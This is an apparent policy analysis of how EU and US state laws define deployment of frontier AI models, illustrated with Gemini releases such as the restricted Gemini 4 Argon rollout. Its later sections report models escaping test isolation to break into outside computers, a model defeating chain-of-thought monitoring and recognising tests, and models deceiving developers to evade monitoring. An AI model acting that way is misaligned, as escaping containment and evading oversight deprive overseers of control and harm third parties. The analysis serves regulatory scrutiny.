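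The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One group of requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

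Neither group, as described, asked about experimental or preview labels, and the Commission does not appear to have acted against any developer over a preview. A dispute could still come later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on a model, so a company that relied on a badly documented preview could start a case.

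### The six release situations

A free experimental release or a paid preview is on the market if people in the EU can sign up for it. If a paid preview follows an experimental release of the same model, the developer's duties began with the experimental release. General availability counts as placing a model on the market only when the public had no access before, as with the Flash models that skipped the preview stage.

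Giving a model to selected outside evaluators cannot by itself place it on the market, because the Code requires them to test it before that happens. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market once a developer first makes it available in the EU to another company that builds products with it, and sets no minimum number of such companies. A confidential trial with a single business customer might therefore count, particularly if the customer uses the model for its ordinary work and not just to report faults.

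A developer has stronger grounds to argue that an unnamed model on a comparison site is not on the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark", and here the developer has deliberately left its name off. It could also argue that it is collecting votes for research. But any visitor can use the model for free through a website, much as in the Commission's chatbot example, and a high ranking is useful advertising. Such a model probably does count as on the market, since otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by hiding its name, but neither the guidelines nor the Code deals with the case.

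Staff-only use usually falls outside the definition, because the developer has not supplied the model to anyone. The Commission makes an exception if the developer uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model would therefore count as placed on the market if it ran a necessary part of a public search engine or screened job applicants in Dublin.

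It is less clear whether a model counts as placed on the market when staff use it to write software or to help train its successor. A developer could argue that the model is not essential because engineers would manage without it, but that argument becomes less convincing as the model does more of the work. The Commission also stretches the Act's wording by applying it to internal use at all, since "making available" means supplying a model, and a court might not accept that reading. The AI Office would still have some information about a model used only by staff. A developer that plans to sell a model with systemic risk in the EU must notify the Commission while developing it, and a signatory's later Model Report must describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models.

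A developer can keep an experimental release outside the Act by withholding it from the EU, because "placing on the market" refers only to the Union market. A trial open to users in Britain and the United States but not in the EU would not count, however many people took part. The developer would have to exclude the EU clearly and unequivocally, including for other companies' products that contain the model. Otherwise, if a customer abroad built the model into an app and launched the app in the EU, the Commission would treat the developer as having placed the model on the market. With a clear exclusion, the customer would be responsible instead. If the developer later opened the model to users in the EU, the duties tied to placing on the market would apply from then, possibly months after people elsewhere had started using it.

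## How US state laws define deployment

Since January 2026, California has required a company to publish safety information about a frontier model by the day it deploys the model. A model counts as deployed once the company makes it available to an outsider, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A paid preview almost certainly meets this definition. A free experimental release that anyone can join probably does too, though a developer could seriously argue that it doesn't. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same wording, which take effect in January 2027.

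### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition is now in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The definition does not depend on price, stability, technical support or the number of users.

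California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It has no alternative test based on ability, so it would not cover a model that matched the best ones but was trained with less computing power than that. Developers must count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes, so splitting training into stages doesn't keep a model under the threshold. A later model in Google's 2026 Flash series could therefore cross the threshold through accumulated training even if the first did not.

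### What is due at deployment

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company.

A *large* developer must add more. This means one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as Google easily does. It must summarise:

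- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to apply its own safety framework to the model

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

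Google's critics looked for such a publication deadline in the Seoul commitments, which contain none. California's deadline is also stricter than the European rule in one respect, because the public gets the report on the day of deployment. But California's law requires only summaries, which a company can put in an ordinary model card. The company may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

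SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests, but it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy.

California's SB 53 could make Google's definition of external deployment enforceable. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google must assess a frontier model before releasing it to anyone outside the company, apart from some small, low-risk releases. If Google relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, it could face a penalty for skipping the assessment, even if the release fell within the law's exclusion for development and evaluation. Google can rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

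SB 53 does not give outside evaluators a right to examine a model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, and a company that used them might not have to name them. But if the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not have waited until August 2025 to give even a general account of the model's outside testing.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applies whether or not a model has been deployed. It would cover an assurance like Google's in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, to the extent the assurance concerned catastrophic risks.

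The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers are liable, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty is a small sum for Google, and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Whether a public trial counts as development or evaluation

The exclusion is the closest legal counterpart to Tulsee Doshi's explanation that an experimental release serves to collect feedback and improve the model, and its wording gives developers real support for that argument. The legislature wrote "primary purpose", whereas the recital to the EU's AI Act refers to a "sole purpose", so a trial can also bring in publicity or customers and still be excluded. The legislature also didn't limit the number of testers or require a contract or confidentiality. A developer could argue that a public trial is the best evaluation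 available because a few hundred specialists can't reproduce the range of things the public will ask.

The exclusion concerns the purpose of making the model available "to a third party", which suggests looking at each kind of recipient separately. A laboratory under contract receives the model to test it. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an essay or some code, and the developer knows this, so they aren't evaluators even if some other recipients are.

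The development or evaluation must also concern "the frontier model", which most naturally means the one the company is releasing. A company may learn a lot from a public trial about what to charge, which features to add or how to train the next model, but those lessons don't help to develop or evaluate the current one.

A broad exclusion would also leave a strange gap. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a model. A public trial is not internal use, so if it weren't deployment either, a company could give a model to millions of people without having to give anyone a summary of its risks. The legislature's instruction that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes" and its finding that "timely and accurate information" is needed also favour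 a narrow exclusion.

Since the developer chooses the label, a court would probably look at what the company did. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it came before the law, offers evidence on both sides:

| Sign | Free experimental release, from 25 March 2025 | Paid preview, from 4 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Anyone who signed up, and all users of the Gemini app after four days | Any paying developer |
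| Payment | Free, with higher limits for the app's paying subscribers | Billed |
| Marketing | Google said it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people | At launch, Google had promised higher limits for "scaled production use" |
| Use inside products | Part of Google's own chatbot app, though Google warned developers against production use | Outside developers built it into their apps |
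| Feedback | Google gave it as a purpose of the release | Google promised to consider complaints about an update after eight days |

A company learns little more about a model's faults from its ten-millionth user than from its first million, so a very large user base is some evidence that a release is more than a test, though not decisive by itself. Charging users is stronger evidence, since companies usually pay testers. A free release is weaker evidence of testing, because companies also offer finished chatbots free to attract users.

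Feedback is the sign a developer could strengthen most. The developer could enrol participants, decide in advance what it wanted to learn, set an end date and analyse the results before giving more people access. A free trial conducted this way would have a good claim to the exclusion, even with thousands of participants. A button for rating answers would not be enough, because finished chatbots also have one.

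For the first four days, Google could have argued fairly convincingly that the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly an evaluation. That argument became much weaker once Google opened the model to every user of its app. It would be weaker still for the paid preview, because customers were buying the model's answers for their own purposes. Since 2026, Google has told developers they may use previews in production, which makes it hard to describe a new preview as primarily a test.

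An unnamed model on a comparison site is more likely to qualify for the exclusion. Visitors who vote there are evaluating the models, and a developer could treat the publicity from a high ranking as a secondary benefit. California and EU law may therefore differ on this case. Giving a model to selected outside testers is clearly excluded. Giving a business customer early access counts as deployment if the customer mainly uses the model for ordinary work, even if there is only one such customer, because the definition refers to "a third party".

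Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) says the report is due "before making available a new frontier model to third parties". That wording would cover both experimental releases and previews, but the law firm was summarising the statute, not arguing about the exclusion. An official clarification of "deploy" may not come soon, because the term is not among the three definitions that the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must review every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The limits of "deploy" may therefore depend on what the Attorney General decides to take to court.

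### Gemini under the California law

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first main Gemini model that Google released as a preview after SB 53 took effect. If its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, Google had to publish a transparency report by the day of release, 19 February 2026. Google published a model card that day with results from a full evaluation, so it appears to have met the deadline without needing the exclusion.

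It is less clear whether the card was complete. Its short summary of the tests may be enough, since the law requires only a summary. The missing information about outside testers is a bigger problem, because a large developer must summarise the extent of their involvement. If nobody outside Google took part, Google should probably have stated that in the card. It may have disclosed this in another document, so the card alone doesn't establish a violation.

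Google deployed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law required no report for it even though the model remained available until March 2026. The exception would be if Google deployed a substantially modified version after the law took effect.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The company therefore makes the first judgement about an updated preview, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. Moving a model from preview to general availability is not a modification, so declaring the unchanged June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro stable would not have required another report.

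If the law had applied in 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have missed the deadline even with the exclusion. If the free experimental release was primarily an evaluation and deployment began only with the paid preview, the first model card would still have been 12 days late, and the first dangerous-capability results 24 days late.

### Models that only staff can use

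Staff-only use is not deployment under SB 53, because no third party has access, but the law regulates it separately. A large developer's framework must cover how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

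The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer must report a *critical safety incident*, such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, within 15 days of discovering it. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A model can cause a reportable incident even if it has never been released. The public will learn of incidents mainly through annual reports of anonymised, combined information,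 which begin in 2027.

When a company runs a new model in the background of a search engine, it is hard to say whether the model is deployed or only in internal use, because people see its effects but can't send it requests. The European Commission would probably treat such a model as on the market. California's phrase, "available to a third party for use", fits less clearly, because the public uses the model only indirectly, through the search engine.

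### New York, Illinois and the vetoed bill

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definition of "deploy" as California's law, including the exclusion.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (2026) again defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, excludes access for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". For Illinois, the table takes the terms of the exclusion, the disclosure statement and the internal-use schedule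 from the engrossed bill.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Primary purposes excluded from "deploy" | Developing or evaluating the model | The same | Researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Disclosure statement needed to develop, deploy or operate a model | No | Yes | Yes |
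| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or one the state office agrees to | Every three months, or one the state agency agrees to |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

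If the final Illinois act kept the word "researching", it could help a developer that put an unnamed model on a comparison site. It would help less with an ordinary preview, because the research must be about the model itself. A chemist who uses a preview to study a molecule is not researching the model.

New York and Illinois add a duty that developers can't postpone by labeling a model experimental. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, so a company that develops or operates its models there needs one even if it hasn't deployed them. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and contains no test results. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

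New York may also settle the meaning of the exclusion sooner than California. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules and consider further publication requirements, and the office could use its rulemaking power to explain when a public trial is primarily an evaluation. However, the act's operative sections contain no instruction to construe the law liberally, so a developer defending a free experimental release would face one fewer argument than in California.

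Illinois's audits may bring closer scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier models. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see unredacted documents and checks compliance with the section that includes the duty to report at deployment. If a company opened a model to the public without a report and called the release an evaluation, the auditor would have to consider whether it was one. The company would then have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit.

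The audit and framework duties in Illinois begin a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill sets no separate starting date for the transparency report, so a preview opened in 2027 would apparently need a report. But the report's risk summaries cover assessments made under the framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. This may matter little for Google, which already needs a framework in California. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which is also the source for the penalties in the table.

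The California Legislature's earlier attempt to regulate frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in late August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. He convened a group of experts, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Because of the veto, SB 1047 placed no duty on Google when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

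### The prospect of federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws through *pre-emption*, the rule that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was still promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace what Pozza and colleagues call a "fragmented patchwork of state laws". Pozza and colleagues expected the RAISE Act to take effect on schedule in January 2027. California's duties still applied, because a campaign for new legislation doesn't suspend state law, and Illinois enacted its own law during the campaign.

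Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard for frontier models, because developers will operate the same models in those states and across the country. A company that prepares a report for a preview in California has done most of the work the other two states require.

The state laws defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting safety incidents, but this does not replace the transparency report. Under the broader provision in the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer could satisfy the whole act to the extent that it met a designated federal standard, provided that standard also required independent audits. A future federal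 law could therefore change what a developer must do for a preview in Illinois even if Congress left the state laws in place.

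## Restricted releases and internal use

The PauseAI UK letter treats a model as deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. That rule is easy to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but harder when a company first gives a model only to chosen organisations, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Google published Argon's safety report on the day it opened the model to paying customers. The report was on time if deployment means public access, but about two weeks late if it means the first outside use. A rule based on public access also does not cover anything that goes wrong while only the developer's staff can use a model.

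### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Its first users were members of the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced the programme four weeks earlier as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber-defence tools. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access.

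Fairwind is restricted, but it had more than 650 member organisations before Argon arrived, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*, including technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members must use logins that resist phishing, and only their internal security teams may use the models. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations and forbids them to share or resell their access. Google spoke only of "a set of trusted cyber defenders", so perhaps not every member got Argon at once.

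According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google planned to give these defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse requests useful for an attack. Google was still strengthening the safeguards for the version it later released to the public.

Google widened access on 13 October, when chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the model was available worldwide to paying developers, businesses and subscribers (Financial Express, *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The cheaper of the two subscriptions costs $20 a month in the United States (Engadget, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*). People using the free version of the app still had to wait (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses,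 and paid users*). Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) describes this step as the start of general availability, so Argon seems to have skipped the public experimental and preview stages.

The cover of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives only a month, but the accompanying post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and the latest version of the model card are both dated 13 October. The post's timestamp is 2 p.m. in New York. Google had already announced the wider rollout by 12:17 p.m., according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers*, though the model had not yet appeared in the reporter's own account. Google may have put the report online before the post. There is good evidence that Google published the report on the day of release, but not that it did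 so before the release.

Whether the report was late depends on which event made it due:

| If the report was due at | Date for Argon | Timing of the report |
|---|---|---|
| First use by Google's staff | Before 30 September | More than 13 days late |
| First use outside Google | About 30 September | About 13 days late |
| Access for anyone who pays | 13 October | Same day |
| Access for anyone, free of charge | Not part of the October launch | Early |

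The period of outside use may have been slightly longer than thirteen days, because early testers had already found a flaw in hospital software when Google announced the model. But the tester Google named was Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, so Wiz may not count as an outsider.

Under Google's framework, the Fairwind stage was the first external deployment, because the April 2026 definition includes small private releases. But the framework requires only testing, not a report, by that point, so a report on 13 October did not breach it. Google said on 30 September that red teams inside and outside the company had tested the safeguards, but did not say in that statement when it ran the dangerous-capability tests.

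California's law could be a bigger problem for Google. If Argon's training exceeded the state's computing threshold, Google had to publish a transparency report by the day it deployed the model, unless the main purpose of the Fairwind release was to develop or evaluate Argon. Google can argue that this exception applies, because it said it would use early testers' feedback to adjust the guardrails. But it had set up Fairwind before Argon as a way to supply working tools, and a hospital's security team that patches its own software with Argon is using the model for its ordinary work. Defenders whose version lacks cyber guardrails also can't tell Google much about how well those guardrails work. Google may still have met the duty with an earlier version of the model card, since its index gives only the date of the latest update.

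The wait had some justification. The first users were vetted professionals, and far fewer people had access than with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A report on half-finished safeguards would also soon have been out of date.

But the report's main finding did not depend on the unfinished safeguards. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching critical levels for helping with cyberattacks and for giving dangerous biological information. Google could have disclosed this in a paragraph on 30 September and left the details for later. It could brief the defenders privately, but the people with most at stake were those whose systems an intruder might attack through a stolen Fairwind account. Google evidently took that danger seriously, since it insisted on logins that resist phishing.

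The report was much fuller than anything Google published in spring 2025. It runs to 217 pages by Mowshowitz's count, with a separate 14-page model card, and its contents list includes sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Requiring all of this before the first outside user got access would probably have delayed Fairwind or produced a thinner report. A short notice at the first outside release, followed by the full report at public release, would avoid both problems.

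### Previews with and without a prompt report

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Gemini previews are usually open to any paying customer, so the two companies use "preview" for different degrees of access. Anthropic published a system card when it announced the model in April 2026, so the public could read about the risks of a model it could not use. A company can therefore publish a system card at the start of a restricted release.

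OpenAI was inconsistent about how soon it published safety reports for its February 2025 releases. It released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published a system card the same day, which shows that a preview can have a prompt report. But it published its safety report on the Deep Research tool, also released that month, 22 days after the tool came out.

### Unnamed models on public comparison sites

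In August 2025, an image model called "nano-banana" appeared on the comparison site LMArena without a developer's name. Later that month, Google announced that it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The nickname remains in use, and Google DeepMind now lists a model card for "Nano Banana 2.1".

On LMArena, a visitor enters a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better answer. The site names the models only after the vote, and it may identify an unreleased model only by a code name. Anyone can use the site, but nobody can select the new Gemini model there. It is therefore hard to say whether the model meets the test in the PauseAI UK letter, which is whether "anyone on the internet can use it".

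The answer should probably differ between testing and publication. An unvetted visitor who wants help with a weapon can repeat a request until the unnamed model happens to answer. Random pairing makes it difficult to work with one model for long, so the danger is lower than with an ordinary public release, but still high enough that the developer needs to test the model before the trial. An image model such as nano-banana raises other worries, mostly about fakes, and the developer would need to check for those beforehand too.

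Publishing the model card is less urgent. It is of little use to people who can't tell which model they are using, and a card with the developer's name on it would end the blind comparison. The developer could reasonably wait to publish the card until it reveals the model's identity, provided the trial is short. Without a time limit, a company could keep a model on such a site for months without having to publish a card.

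Such a promise would also be hard to enforce. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, journalists noticed within days because they knew the model was Google's. People can't ask Google for a missing model card if they don't know the model is Google's.

People can also be unsure which model they are using in an ordinary product. On 13 October 2026, Google's help page for AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, still listed only "Pro" and "Fast" as options and described "Pro" as Gemini 3 Pro. Google had already added 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to the menu, and Search Engine Journal noticed the mismatch. Google had published model cards for the two Flash models, but a user who relied on the help page would not have known to look for them.

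### The case for testing before internal use

Some critics, including Zach Stein-Perlman, think that a rule based on release applies too late because most of the risk comes from a developer's own use of a model. Testing is meant to find severe dangers before they do harm, and some of these can arise without any outside user. A model with access to a company's code could insert a hidden flaw or copy itself to another computer. It could also help build a more capable successor faster than the company's safety staff can check the work. Staff usually get a model well before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and they let it work on systems that customers can't reach.

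The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. Engineers relied on it for everyday tasks such as debugging and moving large bodies of code, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

Some of this work affected Google's own infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that teams of *agents*, copies of the model that carry out long tasks on their own, made changes across Google's data centres that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory. Other agents were rewriting over 800,000 lines of the core of Fuchsia, one of Google's operating systems, but Google was still auditing that code and had not yet put it into production. If Argon had introduced a serious flaw that reviewers missed, the flaw could have reached people who had never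 used Argon.

The best evidence that such risks are real is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models escaped from isolation while the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Arab News, OpenAI had not yet released one of the two, so a model that took part in the attack was not deployed under any definition based on outside access.

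Requiring tests before internal use, the usual remedy, would not by itself have prevented the incident, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The company first needed a test environment that could contain them. Google says it now uses sealed, isolated environments for high-risk training and evaluations. A developer needs these safeguards before it knows how capable the model is.

Google's own results support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of Google's tests for deception. By October 2026, Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the level at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight. Google monitors the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz concludes from the report that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring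 when it has reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

He also found that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results before release are less reassuring, and it would make sense to keep monitoring its behaviour in real work, which begins inside the company.

There is less support for the more alarming claim that internal use already lets AI development run ahead of human control. In the Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This is one company's assessment of itself, but it addresses the claim directly. Financial Express reports that code submissions by agents inside Google rose by more than 35% after staff began to use Argon. That modest increase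 is consistent with Google's finding, and more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

### Why release still matters

The risks of internal use are a good reason to test models earlier, but release still matters because it adds a danger that internal use mostly lacks. A company's employees are few compared with the public, and the company knows who they are and can monitor what they do. Once it opens a model to anyone who can pay, some of the new users will want to break into networks or make weapons. Two of the three levels that Google could not rule out for Argon concern this kind of misuse. A developer could reasonably let its engineers use a model with dangerous biological capabilities while it works on safeguards for public release.

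Outsiders can also observe when a model is released, but not when internal use begins. Anyone could see when Gemini 2.5 Pro opened to the public, and reporters could count the days until the model card appeared. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon by 30 September, but the announcement gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google tested the model first. They would have to trust the developer even more for a promise to test before internal use than for the promises of 2023 and 2024.

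Internal use doesn't always have a clear first day, either. The researchers who train a model need to try out unfinished versions throughout to find out whether the training is working. A rule against any use before a full assessment would also forbid the assessment, which requires using the model. The rule would have to start at some larger step, such as the first use by staff outside the team that built the model, or the first time the model is allowed to change software that customers depend on. Companies would disagree about which step to choose, much as they disagree about what counts as "deployment".

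The first version of Google's framework set out a regular schedule of tests that applied whether or not anyone outside the company could use the model. Google later promised a full assessment before the first external deployment, which is easier to check but does not by itself cover the months before that deployment.

Publishing before internal use would also reveal to competitors what a company was building and might show thieves what was worth stealing. Confidential reports to a government avoid this, and California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of their internal risk assessments to a state office. But people outside government would still learn about an unreleased model only when the company announced it or when something went wrong that the company could not keep secret.
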